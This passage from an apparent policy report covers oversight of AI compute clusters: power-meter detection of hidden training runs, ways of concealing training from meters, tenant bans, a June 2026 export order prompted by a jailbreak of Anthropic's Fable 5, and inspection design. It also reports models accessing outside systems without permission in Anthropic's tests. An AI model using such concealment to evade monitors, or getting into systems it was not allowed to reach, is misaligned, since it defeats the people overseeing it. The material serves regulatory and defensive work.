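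The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out rapid changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. Inspectors would have to own the meter and seal it against tampering, but they wouldn't have to trust the chips or the operator's software and staff.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of concealment at different strengths. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 combinations. The strongest concealment they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but large runs last for weeks, so the tracker can use many recordings. By combining a full day of them, it caught 87% of these concealed runs when set to raise a false alarm on no more than 0.1% of training-free runs.

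Concealment also required the developer to use 93% more computing to train an equally good model, so a run that would take 10,000 accelerators 29 days would take 56. Another version of the concealment required 267% more computing but worked less well, and the method detected every run that used it within six hours.

Longer monitoring might not catch the remaining 13% of runs under the strongest concealment. For nearly all of them, the evidence did not grow over time, so a regulator should not assume that it will eventually detect a given run.

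All of these detection rates come from simulated data. The simulation of training relies on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. Companies keep facility-wide measurements private. The figures for extra computation come from real training, though on a model with only 30 million parameters. The telemetry and probe studies used real chips throughout, so their accuracies of 98.2% and 97% are better evidence of what sensors can do, but the studies were much smaller in scale. Their figures are hard to compare with the tracker's because accuracy combines missed training and false alarms in one number.

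The invented facility also differs from the simulated one. In the main simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the AI load, though detection still worked when its share fell to 20%. For a run on just over 5,000 accelerators to make up 20% of the load on a meter, that meter could cover only about 25,000 accelerators, so the site would need at least four. Tenants run many lawful training jobs there, and the tracker would detect those too. Some operators install equipment that smooths their power use to protect the grid, which could remove the rhythm from the readings, so inspectors should put their meters between that equipment and the chips.

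### How many alarms would be false

Even with a very low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if violations are rare. Suppose that one day-long job in 1,000 is forbidden training, each job has its own meter, and every forbidden job uses the strongest concealment tested. Out of a million jobs, 1,000 are forbidden, and the method catches 870 of them. It also raises false alarms on 0.1% of the 999,000 lawful jobs, or 999 of them, so about half of all alarms are false.

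| Forbidden jobs | Real alarms per million jobs | False alarms per million jobs | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,700 | 990 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 870 | 999 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 1,000 | 92% |

Better detection would barely help, because half of the alarms in the middle row would still be false even if the method caught every forbidden job. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% at the same detection rate would lower the false share to 10%, but a stricter threshold would probably miss more runs. The real false-alarm rate could also be higher than 0.1%. Kimpson and colleagues recorded three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, 63% of the alarms in the middle row would be false.

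The chip-level methods would produce more false alarms. If the 3.06% false-positive rate for telemetry applied to whole jobs, inspectors would get about 31 false alarms for each real one. At the rate in Kimpson's experiment, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the site would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before treating them as an alarm.

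### What should follow an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. An alarm can have innocent causes. Servers that process large batches of prompts in step may produce a rhythm like that of training, and so may a chip's power-management system.

Repeating the same measurement won't rule these causes out, because a harmless rhythm can return the next day. A different kind of check is far more useful. Suppose inspectors re-run part of the declared job after each alarm, and this test catches 90% of forbidden jobs but wrongly fails 5% of lawful ones. If its errors are unrelated to the meter's, about 94% of the jobs that fail both tests will be real violations, up from 47% after the alarm alone. These error rates are invented, but the improvement shows why inspectors should combine methods.

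At the invented facility, the operator could have an hour after an alarm to preserve the job records, network logs and checkpoints for the chips behind that meter, and a day to identify the job responsible. Inspectors would compare its answer with the declared jobs and with a list of equipment known to cause similar rhythms. If they still had doubts, they would re-run part of the job or examine the machines, using whatever access the licence gave them.

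If nobody could explain the alarm within three days, the operator would save a checkpoint and pause the jobs behind that meter. A mistaken pause would delay tenants' jobs without losing their work. The deadline should be much shorter when several meters raise alarms together, because a very large run could pass the cap within three days. One unexplained alarm would rarely justify suspending the whole site.

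### Measuring the size of a run

Even a correct alarm shows only that training is taking place. To enforce the cap, inspectors also need to know the size of the run, because the sample letter allows training on 4,000 accelerators but forbids it on 6,000, and runs of either size could produce the same rhythm.

Every operation uses energy, but the same energy reading could represent very different amounts of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format and the values in the calculation.

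Researchers assumed that inspectors had a perfect meter and knew the number format of the declared work. Even then, the most an operator could hide was between 41% and 116% of the machine's capacity in that format. They demonstrated the lower figure on real chips and calculated the upper one as a worst case. The upper figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster format.

If inspectors also re-ran the declared work, the worst case fell to 34%. But this requires knowing the chips' clock speed, which inspectors have no practical way to check yet. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays at about 100%. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chips reduced the figure to 5.9%.

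At peak speed, the hypothetical facility could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in 180 days. Even 5.9% of that is more than nine times a 10^25 FLOP cap. This is a rough guide, since Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their calculation from one chip to a whole site.

Inspectors can still use the hardware estimate to calculate an upper bound on a run's compute, by assuming that every chip behind the meter worked on the run for as long as the rhythm lasted. If a hall of 10,000 accelerators produced the rhythm for 30 days, the run could have used up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The regulator could then require the operator to prove that the run was smaller.

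The operator could make the cap much easier to check by confining all training to halls of 5,000 accelerators and making the links between halls too slow to exchange gradients. The size of each hall would then limit the number of chips in a training run. The other halls would run only inference, so a meter there would only have to detect training, which meters do far better than they measure the size of a run. Inspectors would still need reliable job records to enforce a limit on total operations, including any inference that feeds reinforcement learning.

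## Barring particular tenants

A training cap limits every tenant, including those that did nothing wrong. If inspectors at the invented facility find that one tenant asked the operator to leave its jobs out of the reports, the regulator could bar that tenant and let the other 199 carry on. But the operator has to be able to tell who is barred. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two AI models made by Anthropic. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

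### Carrying out a bar

An order barring a tenant should identify it by something more stable than a trading name, such as a company registration number, and list its accounts at the facility. The order should also state whether the bar covers everything the tenant does there or only training.

The operator must then find out which other tenants belong to the same group. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that providers identify each large customer's beneficial owners. They use the US Treasury's definition, which covers any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Because that definition covers only individuals and a barred tenant is usually a company, the order also needs a test for corporate owners.

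Whether a tenant partly owned by a barred company is also barred can depend on how indirect ownership is counted. Suppose the barred company owns 10% of another tenant directly and 60% of a holding company that owns 45% of that tenant. Multiplying along the chain gives an indirect share of 27%, for a total of 37%. But the barred company controls the holding company, so the regulator could reasonably count the whole 45%, for a total of 55%. With a 50% threshold, the tenant would be barred only under the second method. The order should state the threshold and the method. It should also require the shares of several barred owners to be added together, and cover control without ownership, such as a right to appoint most of the board.

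American export law has not settled whether restrictions on a company also cover its subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters may not supply with certain goods without a licence. For years, a listing did not automatically cover a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau extended listings to any company that listed entities own 50% or more. It then suspended the change from November 10, 2025, and the suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless the Bureau extended it. A cluster licence would be safer if it set its own ownership test.

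Ending a tenant's access takes more than closing its account. When Anthropic withdrew its models, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to look for indirect connections, such as internal tools, automated agents and outside vendors, that might keep routing requests to a suspended model. At a cluster, the operator would look for scheduled jobs, access keys built into software, and computing time that the tenant bought through a reseller. It should also save a checkpoint before stopping any training run the tenant has in progress.

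A barred tenant will leave behind data, code and perhaps a half-trained model. The operator should handle them according to the reason for the bar. If the regulator fears the model itself, letting the tenant download the weights would defeat the purpose of the bar, and deleting them would destroy evidence. The operator could keep an encrypted copy and give the key to a third party. If the tenant was barred only because of who owns it, it may have a good claim to get most of its property back. In either case, a hospital's patient records should go back to the hospital.

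The operator has to confirm that the barred tenant has gone. Inspectors can try the old credentials, check that no jobs run under the tenant's accounts, and ask resellers to certify that they have cut it off. They should also watch the 20,000 newly freed accelerators. If a little-known tenant takes over most of them within a week, inspectors should ask who owns it and who is paying. The barred tenant may also rent from another provider, which a bar at one facility can't prevent.

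### Named companies and categories of people

A regulator can bar a company by name or bar everyone who fits a description. The Commerce Department has often named companies in its "is-informed" letters, which privately tell the recipient that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department's letters about semiconductor exports to China have covered dealings with specific companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

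A bar on named tenants is easy to apply, and a tenant can tell at once whether it is affected. However, someone has to keep the list up to date. S&P Global (2026), citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that by July 2026 the Bureau had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A company formed during that gap would not be on the list, whoever ran it.

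Barring a category of tenants covers new companies automatically, but the operator has to decide who belongs to the category, which is manageable if it depends on something the operator already records. In 2024 the US Treasury prohibited certain cloud-based business software services to persons located in Russia. RegAlert's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) notes that the ban exempted entities owned by Americans and had a start date of September 12, eight weeks after the notice appeared. Providers usually have some idea where a business customer is, but they are much less likely to know the citizenship of each person who logs in.

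### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

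At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. The requirement would last until the Bureau sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

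The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore disabled both models for all customers that day, but its other models stayed available.

Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic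 had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The government also criticized Anthropic's response. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us," as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. These accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic may have been willing to repair the model but not to withdraw it first. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,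 cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that exposed a few simple, already known flaws, and said that no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It also objected to the process, because the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Later tests supported its claim that the jailbreak was minor, though Anthropic ran them itself. Every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

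The government has not published its technical evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side judged the danger better. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

Access returned in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time." According to Bove, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June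 30, after 18 days. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for joint research.

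### Whether the operator can sort its users

The June order restricted two models under export law, not a facility under its licence, and Anthropic was providing an online service rather than renting out chips. Sorting barred users from permitted ones is also much harder for a service with hundreds of millions of users than for a cluster with 200 tenants. Even so, the case is the best recent evidence of how a bar on some users can turn into a shutdown for all of them, since a restriction stays partial only if the operator can separate the users it must remove from those it may keep.

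The partial return of Mythos 5 worked because Anthropic no longer needed to know each person's nationality, as it had under the government's first letter. Under the second letter, it needed to know only which organisation a user belonged to, and a foreigner at an approved organisation could use the model like anyone else. A cluster operator should likewise be able to cut off a company within hours. It would struggle to bar all foreign nationals, since a tenant's engineers may share accounts and the tenant may be running a chatbot with millions of users. An order for a cluster should normally apply to tenants and not to their staff or customers.

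Nationality was also a poor match for the danger. An American could have used the same jailbreak, and the known fix was a better classifier, which doesn't depend on who the user is. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, it was unclear whether Anthropic had changed foreigners' access at all. The government seems to have used the category that export law offered. A regulator with a purpose-built licence could have ordered Anthropic to block the risky requests for everyone until it had fixed the safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticises the lack of such proportionate remedies in the United States.

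Even a well-chosen category of barred tenants needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose the regulator bars every tenant that a certain foreign government controls, and the operator can confirm the owners of only 150 of its 200 tenants on the first day. Removing the other 50 would probably cut off most of them needlessly, but keeping them all could leave a barred tenant in service. The order could let unconfirmed tenants continue for 14 days at their current level of use, with no training on more than 500 accelerators, while they prove who owns them. Without such a grace period, a penalty for serving a barred tenant by mistake would push the operator to do what Anthropic did.

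If a statute let the regulator decide whom a licensed cluster may serve, a facility licence would also avoid a legal dispute that followed the June order over what counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the order is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's 2009 opinion that remote computing is not an export, and with similar opinions from 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about the models, whose users see answers but never the weights. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers.

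### Know-your-customer checks for computing

An operator can sort its tenants quickly only if it has already collected the right information about them. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider would run bank-style checks on any customer whose total computing passed a threshold. It would record the customer's registration, directors and owners, and compare them with government registries and sanctions lists. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it. Customers with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern could count as high-risk, and the provider would report them to the government.

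Under the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, the provider would also have to keep records of the customers it refused. If a customer broke the rules, the government could order the provider to pause or end that customer's service, so barring a tenant would in effect be a way to enforce the scheme.

Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold for customer checks at the amount of computing used for models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of developers had reached in 2023. Most tenants of the invented facility would fall below it, and a barred company could return unchecked as one of them. They also mention a tiered version, with light checks for every customer and full checks for the largest. That would suit a licensed cluster better, because the operator would know at least the legal owner of every tenant before any bar began.

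These checks have weaknesses. A customer can use a shell company to hide its identity or split its work among several accounts, and competing providers may fear that antitrust law forbids them to share information. Providers also can't easily verify what a customer says about its purpose, especially if it uses hardware designed to hide its data from them. Egan and Heim draw another warning from banking. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

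In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed checks of this kind, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs by them. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes how the Secretary of Commerce could also have prohibited or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed and not enacted, and no final version is known to have followed. The rule covered only foreign customers, so it would have given the regulator no information about an American tenant that hid its jobs.

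Congress has considered a more direct power. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to remote use of American technology that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists it as still before the Senate Banking Committee. When senators introduced their own version in December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that the Bureau had no authority to require a licence for training a model remotely on American chips. The Bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access has since dealt with part of this problem.

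A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such reports could help with a dishonest tenant, but are unlikely to help if the operator is protecting that tenant.

### Notice, appeal and immediate effect

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on June 23, calling the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company had no apparent connection with the jailbreak. The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the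 models for safety.

Tenants of a cluster could suffer in the same way. A regulator might remove a tenant because the operator failed to check it properly, even though the tenant had answered every question honestly. Or the regulator might act on evidence that the tenant has never seen. A company that loses access to 20,000 accelerators has much the same claim to a hearing as a person the NRC removes from licensed work.

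Notice also has practical benefits. Ownership records contain errors, companies have similar names, and the tenant often holds the documents that would clear up a mistake. A regulator that expects a challenge also has to assemble its evidence. In an earlier dispute, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that it was denied due process, and a judge temporarily blocked the designation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. When the government later produced the record behind its actions, the judge called it "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

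The argument for barring a tenant immediately is that, with warning, it could copy out model weights, delete logs or rush to finish its training run. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying 2 terabytes, enough for the weights of a model with 1 trillion parameters, would take about 27 minutes. Similarly, to stop owners from moving property before an investigation is finished, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can order a bank to block it while the office investigates.

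This argument justifies a freeze, in which the operator stops the tenant's jobs and blocks downloads but deletes nothing. It does not justify permanent removal without a hearing. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 accelerators cost $960,000 a day, so a mistaken five-day freeze would still waste $4.8 million of computing. The order should state that the tenant doesn't pay for that time.

The right procedure therefore depends on why the regulator wants the tenant out. The periods in this table are illustrative.

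| Reason for the bar | When access ends | Data and models | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the tenant hid jobs or is creating an immediate danger | At once, as a freeze | Operator keeps a sealed copy | Within 5 working days of the freeze |
| Tenant belongs to a barred category but has done nothing wrong | Training after 7 days, inference after 30 | Tenant may remove them unless the order forbids it | Before training ends |
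| The operator's breach, with no fault by the tenant | After 60 days, if a narrower restriction won't work | Tenant may remove them, with the operator's help | Before access ends |

A hearing has to be fast to be useful. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls a week after Legion sued, and an ordinary appeal that takes months is little use against a bar that lasts 18 days. Some evidence may have to stay secret, for example if it comes from an intelligence agency, but the tenant should still get a summary detailed enough to answer. The official who decides the case should not be the one who investigated it.

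Tenants most need the regulator to hear from them when they and the operator blame each other. At the hypothetical facility, the operator controls the job records and could protect its licence by claiming that a tenant had asked for the omissions. The tenant's emails and its own logs might show that it made no such request, but the regulator may never see them unless it hears from the tenant.

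## Enhanced inspection

Enhanced inspection means that the regulator inspects one facility more thoroughly than others because of something it found there. For example, when the operator and a tenant blame each other for missing job reports, inspectors can often find out who is right by reading the original logs and questioning the engineers who handled the jobs. This looks like the mildest restriction available, because the operator keeps its customers and its machines keep running.

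Enhanced inspection is still a sanction, because inspectors take up engineers' time, cost the operator money, and may find breaches nobody was looking for. They also collect the evidence that the other restrictions depend on. A regulator can't tell whether an operator is respecting a training cap, or decide when to lift the cap, unless it can send inspectors into the building.

### The nuclear regulator's action matrix

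Since 2000 the NRC has used the Reactor Oversight Process to decide how closely to inspect each American reactor. It also uses the process to judge how serious most violations at power reactors are. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), the agency rates each reactor every quarter on NRC inspectors' findings and on nearly two dozen performance indicators that the plant's owner submits.

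The NRC rates both indicators and findings green, white, yellow or red. The indicator for unplanned emergency shutdowns is green up to three per 7,000 hours of operation, white above three, yellow above six and red above 25. For a finding about reactor safety, staff estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 is white, up to 1 in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. The NRC designed the thresholds so that a colour means much the same thing, and leads to a similar range of responses, whether it comes from an indicator or a finding.

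The NRC groups its colour ratings into areas of safety that it calls cornerstones, such as emergency preparedness and security. The colours place the plant in one of the five columns of the action matrix.

| Column | What usually puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything is green | Baseline inspections only |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two white results in a cornerstone | First-level supplemental inspection |
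| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow or three white results in a cornerstone | Second-level supplemental inspection |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | A red result, several yellow ones, or problems that persist | Third-level supplemental inspection, with attention from headquarters |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC doubts that the plant can run safely | Shutdown |

At the first level, NRC inspectors check that the company's finished and planned repairs are prompt and good enough to stop the problem from happening again. At the second level, covered by the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), inspectors also make their own assessment of whether the same fault exists elsewhere in the plant and whether its cause has produced other faults. At the third level, inspectors also examine whether the NRC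 itself noticed the decline and responded properly before the plant reached Column 4. An AI regulator should likewise examine its own oversight after a serious breach. In the invented case, the regulator received incomplete reports for months without noticing.

A third-level inspection takes a lot of work. The NRC moved Pilgrim, a nuclear plant in Massachusetts, to Column 4 in 2015, and the main part of the inspection that followed took 20 inspectors three weeks, or about 2,400 working hours. The NRC charges plants roughly $300 an hour for such inspections, which would make the bill about $720,000.

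The invented facility earns the amount of the fee in under four hours, so the fee alone would not worry its operator, but publicity might. The NRC publishes each plant's column and assessment letter and holds a public meeting or other event about the year's results. If a cluster's rating were public, its tenants, lenders and insurers would read it, and some would ask for better terms.

To return to Column 1, a plant has to fix its problems and pass the supplemental inspection, and any indicator that crossed a threshold has to recover. This can take years. Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019, three and a half years after it entered Column 4, and its owner permanently closed it less than three months later. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a group that often criticises the NRC, calculated that nearly 20% of American reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous decade in the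 columns for poorer performance. It argued that an effective programme would catch a decline sooner and correct it faster. The figures are old, and a long stay may mean that the regulator is careful or that it is ineffective, but they suggest that closer inspection doesn't by itself fix a plant's problems.

The process is also under revision. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to change it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. The thresholds and inspection levels described here come from manuals written in 2024 or earlier, so the revised versions may differ.

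### Inspecting a cluster

An AI regulator could copy this system's steps but not its measure of risk, because there is no accepted method for turning a missing job report into a probability of disaster. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Inspecting a computing facility is easier than evaluating a model, since most of what inspectors check can be counted. The thresholds could therefore use counts, as in this illustration.

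| Level | What puts the facility there | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Declared jobs explain at least 98% of accelerator-hours | Two announced visits a year and monthly job records |
| Extra | Late or inaccurate reports, or an alarm nobody can explain | A one-week inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Intensive | Unreported large jobs, or a second failure within a year | Resident inspectors, surprise visits and weekly records |
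| Unacceptable | Falsified records, or refusal to let inspectors in | Suspension |

The hypothetical facility would go straight to the intensive level of inspection. An operator that finds and reports its own mistake should get a lighter response, because otherwise it has a reason not to look for mistakes. The NRC, for example, sometimes leaves an old design flaw out of a plant's rating if the company found the flaw itself.

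Once on site, inspectors would begin with the scheduling software. Its logs show what ran, and its change history shows who altered the job labels and when. If an engineer changed a label an hour after a tenant's email, the timing would be better evidence of the cause than months of correct reports. Contracts, bills and internal messages could show whether the sales team had promised a tenant privacy that the licence didn't allow.

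Inspectors would need to walk through the building. In the machine halls they can compare serial numbers with the operator's inventory, and in the network rooms they can see which halls are linked by cables fast enough for a single training run. They would also need to check storerooms and loading docks for accelerators that may have arrived without appearing in the inventory. If the site has sealed power meters, inspectors should check the seals and confirm that no cable bypasses the meters. Engineers and sales staff should be able to talk to inspectors without a manager in the room, and to contact them later in confidence.

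Announced visits are useful when inspectors need particular people and documents ready, but surprise visits are better for seeing what the machines are doing. Nuclear plants must give NRC inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Security staff at a data centre would need the same instruction, because an operator can pause a computing job much faster than nuclear plant staff can hide a physical fault such as a leaking pipe.

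The law that creates the licence should spell out inspectors' right to enter the facility. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, but they might not treat AI computing as one of them.

Even frequent surprise visits can miss a short training run. Suppose a tenant secretly trains on 10,000 accelerators for the 29 days it takes to reach 10^25 FLOP. Six visits on random days of a 180-day order would have about a 66% chance of at least one falling during the run. If the whole site did the same work in three days, the chance would fall to about 10%.

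Resident inspectors reduce this problem because they are on site every working day. They learn which explanations are normal, and engineers get used to telling them things. They may also come to like the people they inspect, so the NRC limits a resident inspector's stay at one plant to seven years. A cluster changes so quickly that a stay of two or three years would probably be enough. The regulator would still rely on meters at night and at weekends.

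### Tenants' code and data

Inspectors rarely need to see a tenant's code, and even a few pages could reveal a training method that the tenant spent years developing. For most checks, inspectors need only know which account ran a job, on how many accelerators and for how long. The operator can send that information to the regulator's office.

If inspectors need the code, for example to re-run part of a job, they could read it on an offline computer at the facility. The tenant could watch and object to anything in the inspectors' notes that would reveal a trade secret, but the regulator should settle the objection. Model weights, training data and users' conversations need stricter handling. An inspector can compare hashes to confirm that a hospital's job started from the declared weights, without opening any patient records.

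American federal employees already commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority. The regulator's contractors should face the same penalty, and an inspector who has read a tenant's code should have to wait before working for one of that tenant's competitors.

Attackers will also target the inspectors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A regulator with detailed records of every licensed cluster would be a more valuable target, which is a good reason to leave the most sensitive material at the facility.

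### How many records to check

Inspectors can't read every job record in depth, so they take a sample. Suppose the operator has 2,000 job records and 20 of them are in breach. If inspectors choose 100 at random, each bad record has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. The chance of finding at least one is:

> chance ≈ 1 − (1 − sample ÷ all records)^(number in breach) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The table shows how the chance changes with the size of the sample and the number of bad records.

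| Records checked | 20 in breach | 2 in breach | 1 in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| 100 | 64% | 10% | 5% |
| 200 | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| 300 | 96% | 28% | 15% |
| 500 | Over 99% | 44% | 25% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every bad record they check. If they recognise only half, the 64% drops to about 40%. Even if inspectors check 100 records and find nothing wrong, they can't be 95% confident that no more than 50 of the 2,000 are in breach.

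Choosing records by risk works much better if the inspectors' suspicions are sound. Suppose 400 of the jobs look risky, because they were large or ran for a tenant with unclear owners, and contain 10 of the 20 breaches. Taking all 100 records from this group raises the chance of finding a breach to about 95%. But if the suspicions are wrong and the group contains no breaches, the chance is zero. Inspectors can reduce this risk by taking 80 records from the risky group and 20 from the rest, which gives them a 91% chance if they are right and 22% if they are wrong. The operator also can't assume that ordinary-looking jobs won't be inspected.

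Random sampling is a poor way to enforce a training cap, because a single forbidden run is enough to defeat the cap and a sample of 100 jobs would find it only 5% of the time. Inspectors should look at every job above a certain size and sample only the smaller ones. They should also group small jobs by tenant and starting weights, since several may be parts of one run.

If the operator left a run off the list, inspectors couldn't find it by sampling the entries, or even by reading all 2,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar omission, apparently unintentional. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its models might have had internet access, and found three cases of a model getting into a real outside system without permission. In August, while assembling files for an outside review by METR,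 it noticed that its own search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Inspectors have to start from the machines to find jobs missing from the records. During a surprise visit, they can pick accelerators at random and check whether the job each one is running appears in the records. If an unlisted run occupies 10,000 of the site's 100,000 accelerators, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of finding it. This won't catch a run that has already ended, so inspectors also have to account for the site's total chip-hours. An operator could still disguise the run as a listed job, which only a closer look at that job would expose.

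### Evaluators inside AI companies

Six METR employees at Anthropic are the nearest thing AI has to a resident inspector. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for every frontier AI company to host similar evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

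Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the METR team had started. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

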